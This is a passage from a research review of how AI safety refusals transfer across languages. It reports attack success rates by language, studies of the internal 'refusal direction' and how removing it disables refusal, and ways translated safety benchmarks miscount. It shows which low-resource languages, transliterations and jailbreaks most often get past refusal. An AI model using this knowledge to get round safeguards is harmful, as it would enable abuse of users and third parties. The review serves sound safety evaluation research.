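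Results for four Asian languages contradict what word order would predict. Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) paired translated prompts with locally grounded ones and report these average attack success rates for the translated versions. The distances are based on the same eight features as those in the earlier toy table.

| Language | Verb before object | Toy distance from English | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
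| Japanese | No | 0.86 | 25.9% |
| Korean | No | 0.86 | 29.1% |
| Thai | Yes | 0.56 | 36.0% |
| Khmer | Yes | 0.56 | 51.6% |

Refusal transferred less well to Thai and Khmer than to Japanese and Korean, the opposite of what word order would predict. Thai and Khmer also have the same grammatical profile in the toy table, as do Japanese and Korean, so these features can't explain why Khmer did almost 16 points worse than Thai. The amount of text can, since Khmer has far less than Thai. Japanese, which has the most text of the four, did best. Four languages are too few to rule out an effect of grammar, but here it would have to be weaker than the effect of the amount of text.

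Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of a language as a whole from its effect on particular requests. They adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Their model gives the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. *θ* is the model's general safety, and *δ* is its advantage or disadvantage in a particular language. *β* is the difficulty of the request in English, *γ* is the general difficulty of the language, and *τ* is any extra difficulty of this request in this language. *α* controls how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero.

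For example, if *α* = 1, *θ* = 2 and *β* = 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If *δ* = 0, *γ* = 0.5 and *τ* = 1 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%, and two thirds of the added difficulty (*τ*) is specific to that request.

For each of nine languages, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of requests that were harder than in English even after subtracting the language's general effect. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, but between 17% and 27% in the other seven, including Korean and Bengali. Like English, Javanese and Swahili use the Latin script and normally put the verb before the object. They also have the least text of the nine. Among the other seven, however, the share didn't rise steadily as the amount of text fell.

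Script may matter more when a user writes a language in an alphabet not normally used for it, such as Hindi in Latin letters. *Minionese*, a benchmark covering 18 languages in four resource tiers, reports that vulnerability to transliterated requests depends on the script. Ordinary translations use each language's usual script, so this finding doesn't conflict with the weak effect of script in the ten-language test.

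### Language families and broken translations

Migone found that high bypass rates clustered in certain language families, which were broadly the same for every model. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a report from a company that sells multilingual evaluations, covers the same number of models and languages and may describe an earlier analysis of the same test. Requests in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages had 60–90% higher odds of an unsafe answer than requests in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the probability of an unsafe answer divided by the probability of a safe one, so if the Indo-European rate were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be about 41–45%.

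Welo Data found no meaningful effect of basic word order. Its report still describes safety as weakening in "typologically distant languages", which this result doesn't support. The report favors the explanation that some language families have less text, but all 78 languages are low-resource, so differences between families are only indirect evidence for it.

Other research supports that explanation for Niger-Congo, the family that includes Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Zulu. Most of the languages covered in *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) have the same subject-verb-object order as English, so word order can't easily explain a high rate of unsafe answers across the family. But there is far less training text for Niger-Congo languages. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) reports a median of 1.7 megabytes for those in one comparison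 and 3.7 gigabytes for all the others, roughly two thousand times as much.

The same paper shows how word order could appear to matter in a worldwide sample even if it had no effect. In the training data of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the median subject-verb-object language has 11 times as much text as the median subject-object-verb language. If a shortage of text weakened refusal, subject-verb-object languages, which share English's word order, would tend to look safer. But in a sample of subject-verb-object languages from the Niger-Congo family and better-resourced languages with other word orders, the correlation could reverse.

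Poor translation is another possible reason for the differences between language families. Machine translation into a language with little text can produce garbled or endlessly repeated words. Migone found that this problem was confounded with the ordering of families that the models shared, so a family may look dangerous partly because its prompts were broken. The models also differed in which families were most problematic, and those differences remained under every control Migone tried. Broken translations are a less obvious explanation for these differences because every model received the same translations.

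### Why the Indic and European results don't isolate distance

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lost in Translation?* that refusal transfers well to European languages but collapses in linguistically more distant Indian ones. They tested three open models on 280 prompts in English and five Indian languages, then compared their results with rates for European languages that Derner and Batistič published in 2025.

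| Source of the results | Language | Refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derner and Batistič | English | 82.7% | 4.7% |
| Derner and Batistič | French | 83.0% | 4.0% |
| Derner and Batistič | Spanish | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| Derner and Batistič | German | 80.7% | 3.7% |
| Shukla and colleagues | English | 39.3% | 4.7% |
| Shukla and colleagues | Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% |
| Shukla and colleagues | Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% |
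| Shukla and colleagues | Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% |
| Shukla and colleagues | Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Shukla and colleagues | Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% |

The European results come from a different experimental setup, which Shukla and colleagues say produced stronger safety even in English. English refusal was 43 points lower in the study of Indian languages, a difference that language can't explain. The refusal rates for French and Hindi differ by 39 points across the two studies, slightly less than the English gap. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two studies is only conceptual, but they also call the comparison strong quantitative evidence.

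In their own study, refusal was slightly higher in Hindi than in English. Attack success rose in the Indian languages, but typological distance does not readily explain the pattern. Hindi and Gujarati belong to the same branch of Indo-European and have similar grammar, yet the attack success rate was 6.1% in Hindi and 22.0% in Gujarati. Kannada, which belongs to a different family, had almost the same rate as Gujarati.

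Resource level fits only part of the pattern. Hindi has the most text and the lowest rate of unsafe answers, but Assamese has less text than Gujarati and less than half its rate. Answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe, including vague or irrelevant replies, made up about half the total in Hindi and more than half in Gujarati and Kannada. A model with a poor grasp of Assamese might therefore produce fewer unsafe answers than one that understood the requests. A fair test of distance would use the same models, prompts and judge for European and Indian languages, and include distant languages with plenty of text.

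### How well the model knows the language

The amount of text in a language is a rough measure of how well a model has learned it. Atil and colleagues also compared attack success on HarmBench with the models' general accuracy in each language. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.70, so models tended to give fewer unsafe answers in languages where they were more accurate.

Some of that relationship may reflect differences between models rather than between languages. If the correlation pools all 60 combinations of model and language, as the description suggests, models that are accurate and safe in every language will strengthen it. GPT-4o, for example, stayed between 3% and 8% in all of them. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would be a better test.

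Training text and distance could both affect refusal through general accuracy, so accuracy does not compete with them as an explanation the way script does. More training text makes a model better at a language, and an unfamiliar grammar may make the language harder to learn. Controlling for accuracy in a regression, like controlling for CKA, could therefore hide part of the effect of distance.

General ability predicts fewer unsafe answers to plain requests but can predict more when someone uses a jailbreak. Atil and colleagues applied two published jailbreak methods to the same requests. With one of them, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 99.0% of HarmBench requests in English and 58.0% in Telugu, compared with 11.5% and 47.5% for the plain requests. The jailbreak probably works only if the model understands a long and complicated prompt, and Qwen understands English better than Telugu.

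Even for plain requests, the order of languages differs between models. Neuwinger and colleagues give separate rates for translated prompts from WildGuard, another safety collection. The table puts seven of their languages into two groups: four European languages, all Indo-European like English, and three languages spoken mainly in Asia and Africa.

| Model | English | Albanian, Bulgarian, Croatian and Czech | Arabic, Bengali and Chinese |
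|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 4.3% | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.3% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Olmo-32B | 4.1% | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-31B | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-70B | 11.9% | 4.1% | 10.0% |

Apertus-70B was less safe in the European languages than in the other three, while Llama-70B was safer in the European languages than in either the other three or English. A language's distance from English and the amount of text it has online are the same for every model, so they can't explain this reversal. Differences in training data might, because developers choose different languages for pretraining and safety training. Qwen-27B and GPT-OSS varied little across these languages, with unsafe response rates below 1% in all of them.

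The model and the request therefore seem to matter much more than the language alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this by predicting whether individual answers would be safe, and measured success by AUC, the chance that a prediction method gives a safe answer a higher score than an unsafe one, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions based only on each language's average rate had an AUC of 0.531, barely better than guessing. This is partly because 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, which cancels some of the opposite pattern in the others.

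The full statistical model, which accounts for the language model, the request and the language, reached an AUC of 0.940. Without the request-specific gap *τ*, it reached 0.888. It also scored 0.875 on languages left out of the fitting, with no information about their grammar, script or resources, so it often ranked unsafe answers in a new language as riskier than safe ones. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a high score doesn't mean that the model could predict the new language's attack success rate.

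## Whether one internal mechanism of refusal serves all languages

When a model gives an unsafe answer to a Swahili request, it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Much of this research concerns a single direction in those activations.

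### The refusal direction

The refusal direction in a language is the difference that researchers calculate for abliteration, using requests in that language:

*r* = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction largely controls refusal in English. *Minionese* recounts that strengthening it could even make a model refuse harmless requests.

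This invented example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. A request's score is how much farther its activations extend along the English refusal direction than those of harmless requests in the same language. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 3.

| Case | Harmful mean minus harmless mean | Cosine with English | Average score of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
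| English | (3, 4) | 1 | 5 |
| Same direction, weaker signal | (1.5, 2) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Different direction | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| No difference | (0, 0) | – | 0 |

If a model's mean activations for harmful and harmless requests are the same in a given language, the model does not distinguish the two kinds of request, at least on average. If the difference between the means is smaller than in English, or in a different direction, the model does distinguish them, but the distinction doesn't trigger a refusal. The smaller difference is exactly parallel to the English one, so a high cosine similarity between two languages doesn't guarantee reliable refusal in both.

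Changing the activations is a stronger test than comparing directions. If removing the English refusal direction while a model processes Thai makes it refuse less, and strengthening that direction makes it refuse more, then the direction also controls refusal in Thai.

### The case for a shared direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, ran this test in 14 languages from seven families, using machine-translated requests. Removing the English direction greatly reduced refusals in every language where the model normally refused. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had nearly the same effect. Strengthening a direction from English, German or Thai made the models refuse nearly all harmful requests in most languages. Yoruba was an exception. Strengthening the English direction lowered the share of harmful Yoruba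 requests that Gemma-2-9B failed to refuse only from 58% to 28%.

These results are hard to explain if each language has its own refusal mechanism. The Chinese and Thai directions controlled refusal in German, although both languages differ from German in family, script and much of their grammar. However, Wang and colleagues calculated each direction only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse. Their experiments therefore show that refusals use a common direction when they occur, but do not show that most harmful requests in a language activate it.

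They attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in languages other than English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if each request's activations lie close to those of its own kind and far from those of the other kind, and near 0 if the two groups overlap.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: not refused | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Gemma-2-9B: not refused | Gemma-2-9B: separation |
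|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

The Gemma results fit this explanation well, since refusal weakens as the separation between harmful and harmless requests falls. On Llama, only English fits. German has the worst separation of the five languages but reliable refusal, while Yoruba has the second-best separation and hardly any refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is an unreliable measure of whether a model recognises harm.

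Other evidence supports their explanation more directly. The activations of harmful requests that the models answered lay between those of refused requests and those of harmless ones. When the researchers shifted the activations of answered requests in six languages towards those of refused ones, the models refused at least 75% of them. Some of the Yoruba failures may also come from translation, because the Yoruba requests, when translated back into English, were less similar to the originals than those in any other language the researchers report.

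### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The attack success rate in Belarusian was lower, at 16%.

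Ivanova then removed each language's direction and measured the effect on all four languages. The table shows the percentage of the model's original refusals that disappeared, calculated from the published rates. A negative number means refusals became more common.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
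| Bashkir | 1% | 26% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any of the languages. That is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction accounted for 63% of refusals in Belarusian. The percentages for refusals in Bashkir and Tajik are also less certain, because the model refused only 12% and 8% of requests in those languages to begin with.

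The few refusals in Bashkir seem to depend on the same direction as refusals in English, since removing the English direction eliminated most of them. If Bashkir had a separate refusal mechanism, removing the Bashkir direction should have reduced refusals in Bashkir, but they increased. Transfer from Bashkir was probably weak because the Bashkir data gave a poor estimate of the shared direction. Separation was only 0.05 in Bashkir and 0.07 in Tajik, compared with 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.36 in English.

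Strengthening the English direction also helped less in Bashkir and Tajik. The share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, compared with 1% in Belarusian.

The amount of text available in a language explains the differences in refusal better than script or language family does. On the six-class resource scale, Belarusian is in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1, and refusal weakened in that order. Script can't explain the differences between Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, because all three use the Cyrillic alphabet. Family can't either, because Tajik is Indo-European, like Belarusian and English, but gave results much closer to those of Bashkir, a Turkic language. Word order partly fits the results, since Bashkir and Tajik put the verb last and Belarusian usually doesn't. But Yoruba has the same basic word order as English,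 and the model failed to refuse 61.5% of requests in it.

Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three target languages and checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so mistranslation could explain some of the difference, especially in Bashkir.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less in common between English and four African languages. They took the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language and calculated how much of the English direction it retained:

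retained share = cosine with English × (length of this difference ÷ length of the English difference)

The table gives the results for literal translations, halfway through the models' layers or a little later.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

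For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 and the difference was about 59% as long as in English, which multiply to 27%. In the other cases the directions had little in common. The differences were also short, at roughly 28% to 60% of the English length, so they would have retained no more than 60% even if they had been exactly parallel to the English one.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no universal representation of harm. They call their evidence correlational because they didn't change the activations to see whether refusals changed. They also compared languages at the same layer, which may hide similarities elsewhere in the model. In Ivanova's experiment, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for English, but matched it better several layers later. Tokenizers also split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may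 distort the activations before the model has processed the meaning of a request.

Distance from English doesn't explain the pattern well. Hausa, Swahili and Twi all use the Latin alphabet and have the same basic word order as English, but only Swahili retained much of the English direction, and only in Llama. Swahili's retained share was negative in Mistral, and this difference must come from the models.

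### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra tried to separate recognizing harmful requests from refusing them, in 18 languages and three models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, then trained a probe on the model's activations to tell the two apart. The probe's AUC was at least 0.85 in all but the lowest of four resource tiers, including in languages where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to 0.5 (chance) in the later layers.

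They conclude that harmful requests in the third tier, which contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, often produce a usable harm signal, but it is too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the lowest tier, the harm signal itself can break down. They classified most cases as a mixture of the two failures, and found no case where the model suppressed a refusal after a strong harm signal had reached the refusal direction.

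In a search for up to five independent refusal directions, only the main one carried over to other languages. Along that direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless requests in other languages was 62% of the English gap in Aya, 55% in Qwen and 27% in Llama. For Swahili, the gap was near zero in all three models, and Qwen and Aya failed to refuse about 95% of Swahili requests.

A successful probe is limited evidence that the model recognizes harm. It shows that the activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use that information. The requests in each pair also differ by only a few words, such as "inciting violence" and "encouraging peace", so a probe could tell them apart by detecting those words even if the model had not understood the whole request.

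*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes the stronger claim that recognition mostly survives. In its experiments, harmfulness remained detectable in languages where models failed to refuse, but the signal along the direction found in high-resource languages was weaker, as in the toy example. Strengthening this signal could restore refusal, and languages with less text needed a larger increase. However, strengthening it can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so restored refusals don't prove that the model had recognised the harm.

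There is also evidence that recognizing harm and refusing involve different directions in a model's activations. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, the direction used to detect harm is almost perpendicular to the change in activations that produces a refusal. A model could therefore detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse less reliably in one of them.

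Models sometimes fail to recognize that a request is harmful because they can't work out what the user wants. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. But comprehension isn't always the problem. Oppong and colleagues describe a case where Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

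### Shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that connect recognition to refusal. They worked with neurons, the individual units within each layer, in four steps:

1. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to refusals of harmful requests and kept the top 3% in each layer.
2. They discarded neurons that were also in the top 3% for ordinary answers to harmless requests.
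3. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together specifically on harmful requests, or if changing one affected the other more than changing a random neuron did.
4. They compared the links in English with those in each other language. Links that appeared in both are the shared pathways.

To check that these pathways matter, Miao and colleagues disabled them and measured attack success on translated AdvBench requests. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.4% to 52.7%, while disabling an equal number of random pathways left it at 31.2%. The rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. Disabling all of Qwen's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised it only to 82.7%. The pathways evidently interact, so their effects can't simply be added.

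They then trained only the parameters associated with the English pathways, less than 1% of each model. They trained one version on English safety examples alone and another on English examples and translations. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Model and test | Before training | English examples only | English and translated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
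| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2% or 28.1% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Training Gemma on English examples alone achieved 73% of the full improvement on AdvBench and 84% on MultiJail. The result for Qwen on MultiJail is unclear because the paper gives two starting rates. English-only training made the model less safe if the lower rate is right, and slightly safer if the higher one is. Adding the other languages helped a great deal in either case.

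Miao and colleagues explain the difference with an approximation for how one training step changes the safety loss in another language, such as Swahili:

change in Swahili loss ≈ −*η* (*g*<sub>E</sub> · *g*<sub>S</sub> + *α* |*g*<sub>S</sub>|²)

Here *g*<sub>E</sub> and *g*<sub>S</sub> are the gradients of the English and Swahili losses on the shared pathways, which determine how each set of examples would change the parameters. *η* is the step size, and *α* is the weight of the Swahili examples. Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, −1), and *α* is 1. The English examples contribute 2 − 1 = 1 to the improvement and the Swahili examples contribute 2. If the English gradient were (1, 2) instead, its contribution would be −1, so English training alone would make the model less safe in Swahili. Sharing a pathway is therefore not enough for safety to transfer, because training in both languages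 must also change it in compatible ways.

Miao and colleagues found that safety signals on the shared pathways pointed in similar directions in English and every other language they tested. The similarity was generally greater for languages with more pretraining text.

They also tested Gemma on languages that they had left out of the training data, while keeping the others in.

| Language left out | MultiJail attack success before | After |
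|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |

If typological distance limited this transfer, Afrikaans should have improved the most and Korean among the least. Proportionally, Korean improved the most and Afrikaans the least, although Afrikaans had less room to improve and its change was only about five answers. Bengali and Nepali are related and both put the verb last, but Nepali improved much more.

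It is less certain that the method works because it trains these particular pathways. On Llama, training random pathways of the same size reduced MultiJail attack success from 31.9% to 9.0%, while training the selected ones reduced it to 5.0%. Random pathways helped Gemma much less, but LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters, matched the selected pathways on MultiJail. Training the selected pathways also raised Qwen's over-refusal on XSTest from 1.6% to 5.6%, but lowered Gemma's and Llama's.

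### What the two failures imply about distance

Models fail to recognise harm most often in languages with little text, and closeness to English doesn't seem to prevent this. Scottish Gaelic shares an alphabet, a language family and a region with English, but in *Minionese* Llama failed to refuse 98% of the requests translated into it. The rates were 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu, which have the same basic word order as English. These results don't suggest that grammar matters more than the shortage of text.

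Distance from English is an even less convincing explanation when a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse. Refusal directions from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai all control refusal in other languages, so different grammar doesn't prevent a language from using the shared mechanism. The harm signal seems to be too weak or not aligned with the refusal direction. Its strength and alignment probably depend on how much text and safety training the model has had in that language.

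The strongest evidence for some effect of grammar comes from Japanese and Korean. In Wang and colleagues' tests, these two languages had the highest rates of unrefused requests after Yoruba on all three models. On Llama, the rates were 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, compared with 11.9% in Chinese and 10.0% in Thai. Japanese has much more text than Thai, so a shortage of text can't explain its higher rate. Japanese and Korean are also the only two of the 14 languages that consistently put the verb last. Word order might weaken the harm signal, but so might a shortage of safety examples. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the signal's strength in languages with similar amounts of text and safety training but different grammar.

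## How a translated safety test can miscount

Most of the attack success rates compared so far come from translated tests. Someone writes a harmful request in English, a person or a program translates it, the model answers, a judge labels the answer, and the tester averages the labels. Errors can enter at every step, and some raise the rate while others lower it. The table compares the reported rate of unsafe answers with the rate that a faithful translation and a perfect judge would give.

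| Step | Possible error | Effect on the reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| English request | Some requests are harmless | Lower |
| Translation | Softer or wrong wording | Lower or higher |
| Translation | Names or terms left in English | Lower or higher |
| Model's answer | The model misunderstands the request | Lower |
| Judge | Misses unsafe answers | Lower |
| Judge | Flags safe answers | Higher |
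| Average | Leaves out the prompts that work best | Lower |

A test can also get all these steps right and still lack local content, which is a separate problem.

### Errors in translation

Many examples of these errors come from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and prompt injection, which uses conflicting or disguised instructions to make a model break its rules. Participants translated prompts from this set into Cantonese, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Telugu, Farsi, Swahili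 and French, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore led the exercise and ran the models. A third model judged the answers, and people from the participating institutes then labelled the same answers.

Human labelers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the report doesn't say which is which). Scores in other languages were usually slightly lower than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English scores. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, several AI companies voluntarily committed to strengthening multilingual evaluation.

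The participants combined human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results, but some errors remained. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it. If a model helps with the Malay version, it hasn't necessarily failed to recognize harm, because the request is no longer clearly harmful. The effect on the reported rate depends on the judge. A judge that reads the Malay prompt will probably label the answer safe, while one that compares the answer with the English original may label it unsafe.

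Some of the prompts were originally Japanese and were translated into Telugu through English, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second. One model garbled the names of a Japanese student and his school, then declined to share information about a person who did not exist. That counts as a safe answer, although the model had misread the question. Farsi prompts that kept English words mixed right-to-left and left-to-right text, and the Canadian team who assessed them could not tell how much this had affected the answers.

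Machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Even with corrected prompts, the models rarely replied entirely in Cantonese. One model answered half the prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese result mostly measures English and Mandarin answers to Cantonese questions.

Some prompts also stopped being harmful under a different country's laws. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One of the copyright prompts involved a T. S. Eliot poem whose copyright had already expired there, so a judge that flagged a model for supplying the text would overstate the risk.

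### How much translation explains

These examples don't show how much translation errors matter overall, which Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate in their item response study. They collected about 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts in ten languages from 61 configurations of 16 closed models. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, and the researchers counted refusals and replies with no usable detail as safe.

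The formula introduced earlier gives the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The invented values below show how a bad translation changes a single request. "Difficulty" means how hard it is for a model to answer safely.

| Term | Meaning | English | Faithful translation | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* | The model's general safety | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
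| *δ* | The model's advantage or disadvantage in this language | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| *β* | The request's difficulty in English | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| *γ* | The language's general difficulty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *τ* | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| *α* | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| P(safe) | | 95.3% | 91.7% | 40.1% |

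For the faulty translation, the model's side of the formula is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the request's side is −0.5 + 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.0. The difference is −0.2, which *α* doubles to −0.4, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(−0.4), or 40.1%. If one request in 20 had such a fault and the rest were like the faithful one, the average rate of unsafe answers would rise from 8.3% to 10.9%. *τ* would show that a bad translation had caused the increase, which the average alone would not.

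The answers alone can't determine *γ* and *τ*, because raising *γ* by 0.3 and lowering every *τ* by 0.3 would lead to exactly the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 of the 315 requests whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages, and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other requests, they assumed that *τ* was small unless the data strongly suggested otherwise.

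Translation quality, measured automatically, explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ* (a correlation of about −0.10). Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated all 945 translations into their languages, and their ratings had almost no correlation with *τ* (−0.01).

Native speakers found noticeable problems in 106 translations (11%), including 40 that they rated poor or unintelligible. The average *τ* was 0.58 for those 40 and 0.13 for the good translations. Bad translations therefore tended to raise the reported risk, but they were too few to account for much of the variation.

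Mistranslations did account for some of the most extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 rated translations with the highest *τ*, when about two would be expected by chance. The six were Bengali and Chinese versions of four English requests. In one, a question about drugging someone's drink became a question about drinking it, and in another, illegal drugs became medicine. Such changes could make models more willing to answer, and a judge may still treat some of those answers as unsafe. But because the researchers looked for mistranslations among the highest values of *τ*, they would have missed any that made a request look safer than the original.

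Mistranslation can't fully explain the result even for the most extreme request, which was about starting a car without the key. The Bengali version asked about warming up a car and had a *τ* of 8.2, but *τ* was 7.9 in Thai, where the native speaker did not rate the translation as poor. The English request uses a slang term that may trigger refusals more reliably than a plain description does in other languages. In 12 of 30 other extreme cases with perfect translations, native speakers pointed to foreign concepts or a change in how the request came across.

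There are several reasons not to read the 1% as proof that translation hardly matters:

- It concerns differences between requests within a language. If a translator had softened every Javanese request by the same amount, the statistical model would have attributed the effect to Javanese (*γ*), not to *τ*.
- The automatic measures agreed poorly with native speakers. The correlation was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and only 0.09 in Chinese. Nobody rated the Javanese or Swahili translations by hand.
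- Some anchors may be wrong. In a simulation where half the requests differed between languages in a realistic pattern, 27% of the chosen anchors were among the ones that differed.
- The highest values of *τ* depend on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with another language, the lists of the 100 highest values shared only about 55 entries on average.

The study tested only closed models, most of them smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

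### Misunderstood requests that count as safe

The 22 configurations that were least safe in English were all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. Different settings of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 are not independent cases. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. Across all the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. On the XSafety prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, although fewer of them were Grok and more were GPT.

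Grok could look safer in Bengali simply because it understood fewer of the requests. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to flag signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, such as a request for a translation or an unrelated reply. They report such signs in 2.2% of answers overall, which matches the average for Javanese, Swahili and Bengali without English. Javanese had the highest rate, at 4.0%. Removing those answers and a few that the provider had blocked raised the Javanese rate of unsafe answers only from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate.

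This makes it unlikely that visible incomprehension explains Grok's results. But the check counted every refusal as genuine, even if the model had reacted to a few alarming words without understanding the rest. The 2.2% is therefore a minimum, and it applies to only one family of models.

A stricter measure gives much higher figures for other models. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a request as recovered only if the answer showed that the model had identified the harmful task and responded to it. A refusal counted if it showed that the model understood what the user wanted. In English, six models each recovered at least 97.1% of 105 harmful requests and gave harmful help with fewer than 3%. Their results in Zulu and Yoruba were very different.

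| Model | Zulu: recovered | Zulu: unsafe | Yoruba: recovered | Yoruba: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 3.8% | 41.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 26.7% | 85.7% | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 93.3% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 18.1% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7% | 15.2% | 72.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 31.4% | 81.0% | 52.4% |

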